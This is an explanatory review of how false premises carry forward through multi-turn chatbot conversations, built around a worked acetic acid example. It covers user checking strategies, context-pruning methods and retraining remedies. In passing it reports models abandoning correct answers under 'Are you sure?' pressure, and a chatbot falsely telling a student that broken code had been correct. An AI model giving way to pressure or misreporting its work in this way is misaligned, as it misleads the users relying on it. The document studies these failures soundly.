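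Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed more work. When they were 100 per cent confident in an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. People who had only internet search were even more overconfident, and were right about 35 per cent of the time at the same level of confidence.

People who rely more on an AI system seem less likely to check its answers at all. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Some participants also treated logical fallacies in the system's explanations as a sign that its decision was unreliable. Looking for fallacies is sensible, but it can miss an error carried over from earlier in the conversation.

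Prior knowledge also affects whether people check an answer. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how learners handle a chatbot's factual errors in an online science and technology course. According to Stevens News, learners felt no need to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they already knew. People new to a topic know little that an answer could conflict with, and those in the study sometimes assumed that the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors.

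A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies but didn't lead them to consult other resources. Shorter replies may therefore help with faults that a reader can recognise from the text itself, but a reader who doesn't know the subject can't recognise a false fact about acetic acid that way.

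### Errors planted in longer conversations

Most of this evidence comes from people judging single answers. Deutsch and Oca's students saw one solution at a time, and Oliveira and colleagues put each question to the chatbots in a new session. Bo and colleagues' participants held real conversations, but the false premises came mainly from the participants themselves and could appear at any point.

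*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used a task designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. After several failed attempts to fix faulty code, the chatbot told one student that the code had been correct all along, and the student ended the session. This is only one case, and it isn't clear whether the student believed the chatbot.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children set up and tested their own chatbots while software rewrote some of the replies to be wrong but still fluent, with no sign of this in the interface. The software did this while a child's instructions to the chatbot rated low on clarity, detail or coherence, and stopped once they improved. The study tests whether children notice false replies, but it doesn't give them an early mistake that later replies build on.

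*Jarvis* (2026) has the closest design to a test of whether novices miss such errors, though it tests an AI agent rather than people. The researchers wrote a 220-turn conversation about a research paper and planted four false claims in it. None of the claims contradicts anything said earlier, so the agent has to consult the paper to correct them. The same rule would suit an experiment with novices, because they couldn't find the error just by looking for contradictions in the conversation.

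None of these studies tests whether people notice a false premise planted early in a conversation when later answers depend on it. An experiment could give one group of novices a conversation with a false first reply and another group a matching conversation with a true one. The second group is necessary because people who doubt everything would also catch the error. After each new answer, the researchers could ask both groups how sure they are of the first reply, to see whether confidence stays near its starting point or rises with every answer that agrees with that reply.

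## Checking and repairing a conversation as a user

People who don't know a subject can't count on noticing a carried error, so they need to start checking before anything looks wrong. The following procedure requires no expertise, only a source of information outside the conversation:

1. Ask the model which assumptions its answers rest on.
2. Pick the assumption on which most depends.
3. Test that assumption outside the conversation.
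4. If it is false, correct the conversation or start again from a clean statement of the task.

Researchers have tested parts of this separately, mostly with simulated users, so the case for the whole procedure rests partly on reasoning.

In the acetic acid conversation, the user has three answers to check: that the acid's pH is 1.0, that reaching pH 4.74 takes about 100 millimoles of sodium hydroxide per litre, and that the pH will then hold.

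### Asking for the assumptions

The user could write, "List the facts your three answers rely on, and mark the ones I didn't give you." The user supplied the concentration and the target pH, and everything else came from the model. A complete list would include the claim that every molecule of acetic acid releases its hydrogen ion. A non-chemist can't judge that claim but can look it up.

Relying on the model to point out errors is risky. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,600 short mathematics questions that had no answer, such as one about rows containing −6 crayons each. The models handled 18 to 45 per cent of these correctly and usually gave a number for the rest. According to a simple automatic classifier, they mentioned the flaw in the question in 42 to 70 per cent of their wrong answers.

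Many users would ask "Are you sure?" instead. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this question on 2,511 problems that did have an answer. They also tested "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's answer filled in, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never the right answer. The table shows the range across the three wordings.

| Model | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
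|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

The distilled Llama model seems best at correcting its mistakes, though it had few to correct. Out of 1,000 of these problems, it would get about 950 right at first. Asking only "Are you sure?" would then fix 30 to 35 of the 50 wrong answers and make about 410 of the right ones wrong. The second number may be too high, because the scoring counted a reply as wrong if it didn't give the answer in the required format. GPT-4o would fix two or three wrong answers and make five to eight right ones wrong. A user who doesn't know how a particular model usually responds to the question learns very little from whether it changes its answer.

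Asking a model for its assumptions doesn't suggest that its answer is wrong, so it should be less likely to make the model change a correct one, though Lachenmaier and colleagues didn't test this. It also gives the user separate claims to check.

This step fails if the model leaves out the false premise. It might list the concentration and the temperature and never mention ionisation, since models often overlook errors in their own replies. The user can then ask about the working:

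- "Where does the 0.10 in the logarithm come from, and what has to be true for it to be the right number?"
- "Do all three answers describe acetic acid in the same way?"

To answer the first question, the model has to explain why the hydrogen ion concentration should equal the acid concentration. The second question may expose the contradiction between the model's first and third answers. The model might explain the contradiction away, so the user should look for the claim on which the explanation depends and pay less attention to any assurance that everything is consistent.

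The model's list may not match what actually produced its answers. That doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as the list contains the claims that must be true for the answers to be right.

### Choosing which assumption to check

A full list might have ten items, and few people will check them all. The user can ask, "For each assumption, which of your answers would change if it were false, and by how much?" For the acetic acid conversation, the result might look like this:

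| Assumption | Who supplied it | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All the acid ionises | Model | The pH, the amount of sodium hydroxide, and whether the beaker holds a buffer |
| The solution is 0.10 M | User | The pH and the amount of sodium hydroxide |
| Mixing doesn't change the volume | Model | The concentrations, slightly |

Complete ionisation is the claim to check first, because the model is its only source. The concentration matters nearly as much, but the user can read it off the bottle.

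Some evidence suggests that the order of checking matters. In guessing games run by Morosini and colleagues, a program responded to each wrong guess by checking the assistant's earlier interpretations with a simulated user. The assistant needed an average of 20.2 further exchanges to reach the right answer when the program started with the latest interpretation and worked backwards, and 12.0 when it started with the interpretation most likely to be wrong. Someone in an ordinary chat can't calculate those likelihoods and has to estimate them. The consequences also matter, because a doubtful assumption that affects one unimportant answer can wait.

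Users can easily pick the wrong item if the false premise has changed form during the conversation, as it has by the model's third answer. To trace it back, the user can ask what that answer is based on, and keep asking until the explanation reaches something the user said or can look up. The model may also be wrong about which claims depend on which. A user who is unsure can reasonably start with the earliest claim that came from the model alone.

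### Testing the assumption outside the conversation

A non-chemist can look up whether acetic acid is strong or weak in a textbook or an encyclopedia. It is weak, which contradicts the assumption of complete ionisation. The user can also test the original solution with pH paper, which should show a pH of about 3 rather than the 1 implied by the model's answer.

A useful test would give a different result if the assumption were false. Checking the logarithm on a calculator doesn't test the assumption, because −log(0.10) is 1 whether the acid is strong or weak. Looking up whether an acetic acid and acetate solution at pH 4.74 is a buffer doesn't test it either, because such a solution is a buffer whatever the user's beaker holds. A pH strip dipped into the beaker after the user has added the sodium hydroxide would show more than 8, and the user would know that something had gone wrong.

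Opening a new chat is quicker than finding a textbook, and it helps when the model can produce the right answer but has already given a wrong one, as GPT-4 often had in the snowballing experiment. A new chat contains no earlier reply for the model to justify or continue, so a model that can correctly identify acetic acid as a weak acid will probably do so.

If the model lacks the knowledge, a fresh chat will probably repeat the error. Suppose the false premise was a slip that the model makes in one attempt out of ten. The chance that three fresh chats all repeat it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if the model has learned the wrong fact and gives it 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. The user doesn't know which kind of error it is, so a fresh chat that disagrees with the old conversation is a good reason to investigate, but one that agrees isn't enough to settle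 an important question. GPT-5.1, a recent model, nearly always chose the same wrong option on some engineering problems. In such cases the user needs a textbook, a measurement or a person who knows the subject.

The question asked in the new chat should also avoid assuming the answer being checked. "Why is acetic acid a strong acid?" repeats the error, so the user could ask "Is acetic acid strong or weak?" instead. Some chat products store facts from earlier conversations, so the user should turn that feature off or use a temporary chat. It is also worth checking who wrote an outside source, since the summary at the top of search results may be another language model's answer.

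### Correcting the conversation or starting again

If the assumption is true, the user can move on to the next one on the list. If it is false, the user has to decide whether to continue in the same conversation.

To correct the error in the same conversation, the user could write, "My textbook lists acetic acid as a weak acid, and a pH strip in the solution shows about 3. Does that fit your first answer? If not, redo all three answers and list every earlier figure that is now wrong." This gives the model evidence, and the question allows for the user having misread the textbook. A user who only insists might push the model into a new error. The message asks for all three answers because the model might otherwise fix the pH and leave the 100 millimoles unchanged.

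Even after a user restates the whole task, the earlier conversation may still affect the model's answers. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating the user's information in sharded conversations. In Recap, the simulated user reveals the task piece by piece, then restates all of it in a final message. In Snowball, every message repeats all the pieces so far and adds one more. The table gives average scores on programming, database queries, software commands and mathematics.

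| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, restated at the end (Recap) | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piece by piece, restated at every turn (Snowball) | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the task at the end (Recap) recovered 44 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o-mini (16.1 of 36.4 points) and 52 per cent for GPT-4o. Restating it at every turn (Snowball) recovered 31 and 18 per cent, respectively. In their text, Laban and colleagues say Snowball recovers 15 to 20 per cent, which matches their scores for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o-mini. They consider Recap unrealistic because software can't know in advance which message will be the last, but users can restate everything whenever they think they have given all the facts.

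The last message in Recap contains the same information as the single message with all the pieces. But GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Recap than with the single message, even though the conversation had given them extra attempts. This is good evidence that the earlier turns still lowered the scores after the user had repeated everything. It doesn't show how much of the drop came from the models' own replies, and both models are now old. Still, it supports opening a new chat when the whole task fits in one message.

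For the acetic acid problem, that message might be, "I have a litre of 0.10 M acetic acid, which is a weak acid. I want to bring it to pH 4.74 with sodium hydroxide, so that the pH holds if a little acid gets in. How much do I need? State any other facts you rely on." It includes what the user knows, what the user wants, and the fact from the textbook, but none of the numbers the model calculated.

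To make such a message easier to prepare, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. But the summary may mix the model's own claims with the user's. If it includes "initial pH 1.0", the error will arrive in the user's message, and the model may treat it as a fact about the solution. The user should delete anything in the summary that came from the model and hasn't passed an outside check.

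The new message also has to describe anything the user has already done. If the user has added 100 millimoles of sodium hydroxide to the litre of acid, a correct recipe for the original solution will be useless. If the message mentions this addition, the model can suggest a remedy, which here is to mix in an equal volume of the original acid.

Starting again takes more exchanges when the facts took a long time to establish. In Morosini and colleagues' guessing games, an assistant that discarded everything it had learned, except that its last guess was wrong, needed an average of 41.8 further exchanges. One that discarded or checked only the doubtful interpretations needed 8.1. The difference was much smaller in dialogues where users wanted, say, a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Restarting took 3.2 exchanges there and selective repair took 2.6, probably because one question could recover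 a lost requirement. These restarts threw away everything the user had said, and the assistant could misread the user in the same way again. Restarting with a clean written statement keeps the user's facts, so it should take fewer exchanges.

Correcting in place therefore makes most sense when only the latest answer is wrong or when the conversation contains a lot of sound work, such as a long program. Whichever option the user chooses, the new answer needs the same outside test as the old one, because a model can apologise and agree that the acid is weak without recalculating anything. After the user adds the new amount, a pH strip will show between 4 and 5 if the amount is right.

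### What users do when a conversation runs into trouble

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined how people respond to problems in 249,834 real Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations. They wrote questions about them, which Anthropic ran through Clio, a system in which language models label each transcript and group similar ones together. The models labelled 49.7 per cent of the conversations as containing friction, meaning a difficulty that slowed the user down, such as a misunderstanding, a wrong output or an unmet expectation.

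Users took an active step in response in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction. These steps included attempts at repair, but also clarifying questions and pressure on the model to drop a refusal. Users addressed the problem directly in 49.7 per cent, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing information, and reworded the request in another 22.3 per cent.

Only 0.8 per cent restarted the conversation. But Shao and colleagues could count only restarts within the same chat, so they would have missed users who opened a new one. Restarting, which Laban and colleagues recommend, could therefore be much more common than this figure suggests.

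The system also classified friction as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output. Friction was productive in 81.5 per cent of cases when users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3 per cent when they asked for something simpler, and 76.8 per cent when they corrected a factual error. The rate for all direct repairs was 61.8 per cent. Rewording a request tended to be less productive, and when users changed only the language of the request, 19.8 per cent of cases were unproductive.

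These rates don't show that challenging the reasoning caused the better outcomes, because different people use different moves. Suppose that users who know the subject resolve 90 per cent of their problems whatever they do, and that other users resolve 60 per cent. If the first group makes 70 per cent of the challenges but only 20 per cent of the rewordings, then

success after a challenge = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 per cent,
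success after a rewording = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 per cent.

Challenges would look much better even though neither move made any difference. The problems may differ too, since a visible flaw in the reasoning could be easier to fix than a file that the model can't open. To measure the effect of a challenge, researchers would have to randomly assign the user's next move in the same troubled conversations.

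A productive label also doesn't mean the final answer was true. The system judged the transcript without consulting any other source. If a user wrongly insisted that acetic acid was strong and the model recalculated the pH to fit, the exchange could easily be labelled as a factual correction that improved the output. Shao and colleagues developed each question by comparing a model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels agreed 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers revised their instructions until agreement reached 100 per cent on those same ten. They had no way to check the labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

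The study also provides little evidence about errors that nobody notices. The acetic acid conversation contains no objection, confusion or repeated request, so it would have fallen in the half without friction unless the labelling model detected the chemical mistake.

### Learning where a model tends to fail

Users are unlikely to go through four steps for every answer, so it would help to know in advance which answers are most likely to be wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether people can learn this. They showed 20 participants 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each one. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and made the same 20 decisions again.

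Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among participants without graduate training in computer science and by 11 points among the rest. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people the same descriptions and found that they answered no more questions correctly with the model's help. The two results are compatible, because someone can recognise that the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer.

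The lessons also made predictions worse in some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. The 20 questions covered 14 subjects, so each of these figures rests on very few questions. Accuracy also rose from 0 to 63 per cent on questions that fitted none of the taught weaknesses, so part of the overall gain came from something other than recognising those weaknesses.

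The study had no untaught group for comparison, and everyone had seen the questions before, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after most crowdworkers in a pilot misunderstood the task or made little effort. Lists of weaknesses also go out of date as models change, and one written for GPT-3.5 would be a poor guide to a model from 2026.

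Such a list could still help a user decide what to check first. In the chemistry test described earlier, GPT-4o had particular trouble noticing wrong counts and positions in descriptions of molecules. Someone using that model for chemistry would benefit from looking up any such detail before asking a question that depends on it. But the list wouldn't have helped with acetic acid, where the false premise was about how the acid behaves in water.

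## Preventing carried errors through training and context management

Few users will check the assumptions behind every answer, so researchers have looked for ways to stop models from carrying errors forward. Some methods shorten the conversation that the model rereads before each reply, or remove parts of it. Others train the model to respond differently to an earlier mistake that is still in the conversation.

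### Shortening what the model rereads

Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges and compared the full history with four shorter versions:

- the user's messages, with each earlier reply cut to a one-sentence summary written by the tested model
- the last exchange only
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier reply
- no history at all

The study tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). GPT-5 compared each reply written from the shortened history with the one written from the full history, and judged which was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shortened history.

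| What the model reread | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries often matched the full history with about an eighth of the text. But the standard for a match was lenient, because a shorter version could lose more often than the full history and still qualify if the confidence intervals for the two win rates came within 10 percentage points of each other.

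So much text can be removed because later messages often don't need it. The 36.4 per cent of messages that were self-contained need no conversation history. Another 30.5 per cent gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow with only the user's earlier request as context.

Shorter histories also leave less for the model to copy by mistake. When GPT-5.2 carried a distance setting from UMAP code into t-SNE code, the setting was one detail in a long function. A summary of that reply, such as "plotted the data with UMAP," would probably have left it out. In another conversation, a user asked for a new function to split Hebrew text. The model wrote it when given summaries, but when given the full history, it reworked a long function from the first turn instead.

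Huang and colleagues tested whether the content of old replies, and not just their length, causes such failures. They took 96 GPT-5.2 replies that their judge had marked for the three most common kinds of context pollution, replaced all the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random encyclopedia passage contains little that a model could plausibly carry over. Some of the 96 might also have shown no pollution on a rerun with the original history.

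The comparison has two other limits. GPT-5 judged the replies without an answer key, so a reply that repeated a plausible false premise could still win. The old replies in the main test came from the chatbots that users had talked to, not from the tested models. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the tested models' own replies for three of the versions, but they don't report doing so for the fourth, which used summaries.

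### When a summary keeps the error

A summary can preserve a false premise and drop the reasoning that would expose it. In the acetic acid conversation, the model's first reply shows the calculation, −log(0.10). A one-sentence summary would probably read "The solution has a pH of 1.0." When the user next asks about sodium hydroxide, the model can work backwards from that pH to the same wrong 100 millimoles, with nothing in the context to show where the pH came from.

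Whether an error survives summarization probably depends on how prominent it was. Qwen3-4B once wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, though adults narrate both. When the user asked for a new abstract, the model copied the two titles into it. A summary that described the reply only as a paper on child narrators would have removed the mistake, but one that listed the novels would have kept it. A false premise that many later answers depend on is often the main point of a reply, so it is the kind of error most likely to end up in the summary.

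The risk that summaries keep false premises is inferred, since Huang and colleagues didn't test it. An experiment could plant a false premise in an early reply, have a model summarise it, and count how often the premise survives and how often the summary still marks it as an assumption. Developers could also instruct the summarising model to record assumptions, as in "pH 1.0, if all the acid ionises", though this helps only if the model detects that it made an assumption.

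### Choosing when to leave replies out

Leaving out every reply is risky, since doing so in the replay experiments also spoiled some answers that had been right. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a filter that decides, before each new reply, whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier ones. The filter estimates the probability that the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history, then subtracts a penalty for length:

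score = P(full history is better) − λ × (length of earlier replies / average length).

The filter keeps the model's earlier replies in the context only if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the probability is 0.55, the replies are twice the average length and λ is 0.1. The score is then 0.35, which is below a threshold of 0.4, so the filter leaves the replies out.

At one setting, the filter kept over 99 per cent of the full history's performance while using 87 per cent of the tokens. In another evaluation it used 37.7 per cent fewer tokens, and GPT-5.2's replies were at least as good as with the full history on 91.6 per cent of turns. But the filter's underlying predictions were poor, with an F1 score of 0.61. None of the features it used, such as the topic or the kind of request, was a statistically significant predictor by itself.

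Another limitation is that the filter predicts which version the judge will prefer and wasn't designed to find errors. It also keeps or removes all the earlier replies together. If the second of five replies contains a false premise and the other four contain work that the user needs, the filter can't remove the premise without also removing that work.

### Removing only the faulty interpretation

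Loci, the method Morosini and colleagues developed, is more selective. After the user rejects a proposal, it decides what to repair using the scores described earlier, which are the probabilities that each interpretation was wrong. To calculate these scores, it first estimates how likely each remaining option is to be the one the user wants.

Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a flight before 6 p.m., under $200 and without stops. The user has just rejected its proposal, and four other flights remain. If the assistant gives each interpretation a 90 per cent chance of being right, a simplified version of the calculation scores each flight by multiplying together 0.9 for every interpretation the flight fits and 0.1 for every one it doesn't.

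| Flight | Conflicts with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | before 6 p.m. | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| B | before 6 p.m. | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| C | under $200 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| D | before 6 p.m., no stops | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.252. Flights A, B and D would each mean that "before 6 p.m." was wrong, so the probability that it was wrong is 0.171 / 0.252, or 68 per cent. The probability of being wrong is 32 per cent for the price and 4 per cent for the stops.

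The program then checks how likely the most suspect interpretation is to be wrong. If the probability is low, the conversation continues unchanged. If it is very high, the program deletes the interpretation without asking. If it is in between, the program asks the user, here perhaps "Do you need to leave before 6 p.m.?" Deleting without asking avoids an extra exchange at first but may discard something true.

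Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games, first with planted misreadings and then with misreadings that Llama 3.1 8B made on its own. At the highest rate of planted misreadings tested, the top suspect was wrong in 74.4 per cent of failed games, compared with 62.8 per cent for the best alternative, which assumes only one error. The next table gives the average number of further exchanges before the assistant found the right answer.

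| Treatment of the top suspect | Everyday items, planted errors | 200 bird species, planted errors | Everyday items, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask the user | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Always delete it | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Ask or delete, depending on the score | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

Deleting without asking did very badly in the bird game, where lost information was hard to recover, but it worked better than the mixed policy in the dialogues about hotels and similar bookings, where a lost requirement was easy to recover. In the games with natural errors, the mixed policy needed 46 to 79 per cent fewer exchanges than the best alternative, depending on the subject. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-8B, so it isn't limited to one model.

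These results depend on conditions that many conversations don't meet. Someone has to list every possible goal in advance, the user can't change their mind, and the user has to confirm or deny each interpretation correctly, as the simulated user always did. Most importantly, the user has to reject wrong answers. Travellers know when a flight is too early, but a user who doesn't know chemistry won't reject a pH of 1.0 and couldn't reliably say whether acetic acid is strong. The method can therefore correct a model's misunderstanding of what the user wants, but not its factual errors.

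### Keeping side discussions apart

Developers can also let users separate parts of a conversation before an error occurs. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a system, based on software version control, that lets users save a conversation at a chosen point, start a separate branch from there, switch between branches, and copy selected messages from one branch to another. A programmer working in Python could explore a rewrite in Rust in a separate branch without that discussion influencing later advice about Python.

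In 30 software scenarios with deliberately distracting digressions, branching cut the context from 31 to 13 messages on average, but it raised the overall quality of responses by only 2.5 per cent. The largest gain in any scenario was 13.2 per cent. Branching protects the main conversation from errors in a digression, but not from errors made before the saved point, because every branch begins with a copy of them.

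### Training a model to match its own complete-information answer

None of these methods change the model, so an error left in the context can still mislead it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues train models to resist such errors. Their method relies on the fact that a model that goes wrong when it gets the facts over several turns can often solve the same problem when it gets them all at once.

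The researchers used GPT-4o to split school mathematics problems into pieces, then simulated two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds facts turn by turn, as in the sharded test. In the other, the user first gives a complete problem containing wrong numbers and then corrects them. The researchers kept only the conversations where the model answered correctly more often when given the same problem in a single complete message. This gap shows that the model can solve the problem and that something in the conversation makes it less accurate.

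During training, the model writes a group of G final replies to the same conversation. Each reply earns

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + s / G,
s = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pₜ is the probability that the original model would have given to token t of the reply if it had seen the complete problem in one message. Training then makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Chen and colleagues call s the single-turn anchor. In the snowball problem, a reply that starts by working out that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour would score well, because the original model would plausibly write the same thing with all the facts in front of it. A reply that patches the old answer of three hours would score lower. Dividing by G keeps the second part small, so a wrong reply can't earn more than a right one.

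The researchers trained four small models on mathematics and tested them on both kinds of mathematics conversation and on programming. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three tests.

| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers only | Right answers plus anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
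| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

On average, the full method raised scores by about 12.5 points, but rewarding right answers alone raised them by almost 9. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on conversations of this kind, and the anchor added between 2 and 5 points. Scores also improved in programming, which the models hadn't practised, with Qwen3 4B rising from 37.0 to 55.2 per cent.

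The anchor could matter more where nobody can check answers automatically. In one version, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only for matching the anchor, and it did about as well as with both rewards. But they still select conversations by comparing accuracy, and that step requires knowing the right answers.

Training also made the models more selective. Their final replies still closely resembled the previous reply in conversations where the untrained model had ended up right, but less so in those where it had ended up wrong. Because the researchers sorted the conversations by the untrained model's results, this comparison avoids the circularity of their original one. Training had moderate drawbacks. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on complete mathematics problems fell from 78.2 to 75.4 per cent, and conversations about mathematics used 17 per cent more tokens.

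The method can't correct an error that the model also makes when it gets all the facts in a single turn. Suppose a model always treats acetic acid as strong. It would give a pH of 1.0 whether it received the facts together or separately, and with no difference between the two answers, the selection rule would discard the conversation. If the conversation stayed in the training data anyway, the anchor would favour the wrong answer, since the original model would give that answer with complete information. Only the reward for right answers would counteract this, and only if the model sometimes got the answer right.

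### Rewarding a model for holding back

A model can avoid carrying a wrong guess forward by not guessing before it has the facts. Chen and colleagues compare their method with RLAAR, which Ming Li developed in 2025. RLAAR rewards a model for accurate answers and for abstaining when the user hasn't yet supplied enough information. In the snowball problem, a model trained this way should ask for more details in its first reply instead of writing "three hours".

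The comparison uses Qwen2.5 7B. It divides each model's score over several turns by its score on complete problems, so a ratio of 1 means the conversation did not lower the score.

| Training | Mathematics | Software commands | Database queries | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RLAAR | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Single-turn anchor | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
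| Anchor, plus an instruction to abstain | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The two methods perform about equally well on average. Adding a plain instruction to abstain improved the anchored model slightly. The differences between tasks are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues took RLAAR's figures from Li's paper, and RLAAR had also trained on code. A ratio can also rise because the score on complete problems falls.

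Abstaining helps only when something is visibly missing. If the user gives a complete problem with a wrong number in it, the model has no reason to wait, and it has to abandon its first answer when the correction arrives. In the acetic acid case, too, the user supplied everything needed, and the model wasn't aware of filling any gap. These ratios also don't measure how often a model would annoy users in ordinary use by holding back when it could have answered.

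### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues, who measured how readily models repeat planted mistakes, also trained three small models to resist them. They put wrong answers into the training questions, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestion, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same questions without the errors. They trained one set of models on science questions and another on questions about what people in a story think or feel, then tested the models on both question sets and four others.

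Averaging the published scores over all three models and six question sets gives the following percentages of correct answers.

| Error in the test conversation | No extra training | Training without errors | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong earlier replies | 37.5 | 40.9 | 56.4 |
| A wrong suggestion from the user | 33.1 | 32.6 | 52.2 |

Ordinary training hardly helped, while training with errors raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. Nam and colleagues report relative improvements of 43 and 60 per cent over ordinary training, though the scores in their table give 38 and 60. About a fifth of the gain in resisting users' suggestions comes from one case, in which ordinary training reduced Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on science questions from 72 to 14 per cent.

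The gains were also uneven. They were large on questions about people, but on science and general knowledge Qwen3 4B did no better with planted errors than without them. It was already the strongest of the three on those questions.

A more serious limit appeared when Nam and colleagues tested the trained models on their own mistakes instead of planted ones. Each model attempted a question three times in a row, with its earlier attempts in the context but no feedback. Across the three models and two question sets, accuracy after three attempts was only about 2 points higher with planted-error training than with ordinary training, and most of that gain came from one model on one set. Nam and colleagues explain that the training preserves an ability that a misleading context would otherwise suppress, but doesn't add a new one. When a model gets a question wrong unaided, it may lack the knowledge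 to answer it.

Every earlier answer in the planted-error tests was wrong, so a model could score well just by choosing a different answer. A fairer test would include correct earlier answers, as with fine-tuning on early corrections, and check that the model keeps them.

### Comparing the remedies

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can shorten the context or let users branch the conversation, but it often can't retrain the model.

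| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Errors it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of replies | An extra summary of each reply | May keep a false claim and lose its reasoning | Details and code copied from old replies |
| Leaving replies out | A rule for when to do it | Loses useful work | Errors found only in the model's replies |
| Locating the faulty interpretation | A list of possible goals, and a user who rejects wrong answers | Extra questions | Misread wishes |
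| Branching | A saved point before the error | Effort by the user | Errors made in a digression |
| Single-turn anchors | Retraining, and problems with known answers | Slightly longer replies | Errors the model avoids when it has all the facts |
| Abstention rewards | Retraining, and problems with missing facts | Possibly too many questions | Guesses about what the user hasn't said |
| Planted errors | Retraining, and questions with known answers | Possible distrust of right answers | Repeating an earlier answer or a user's suggestion |

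For a booking assistant, locating the faulty interpretation looks the most promising, because most errors are misunderstandings and the user knows what they want. An assistant that answers before it has the facts would gain more from abstention or anchor training. Leaving old replies out of the context is a poor general rule in programming, since it lowered scores in the replay experiments. Developers can combine remedies, for example by giving a retrained model a shorter context, but these studies give little evidence about how combinations perform.

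The acetic acid error is hard to prevent with any of these methods if the model has learned the wrong fact, because neither a cleaner context nor a reward for consistent answers supplies the right one. The correct fact then has to come from training data or from a reference work that the software consults.
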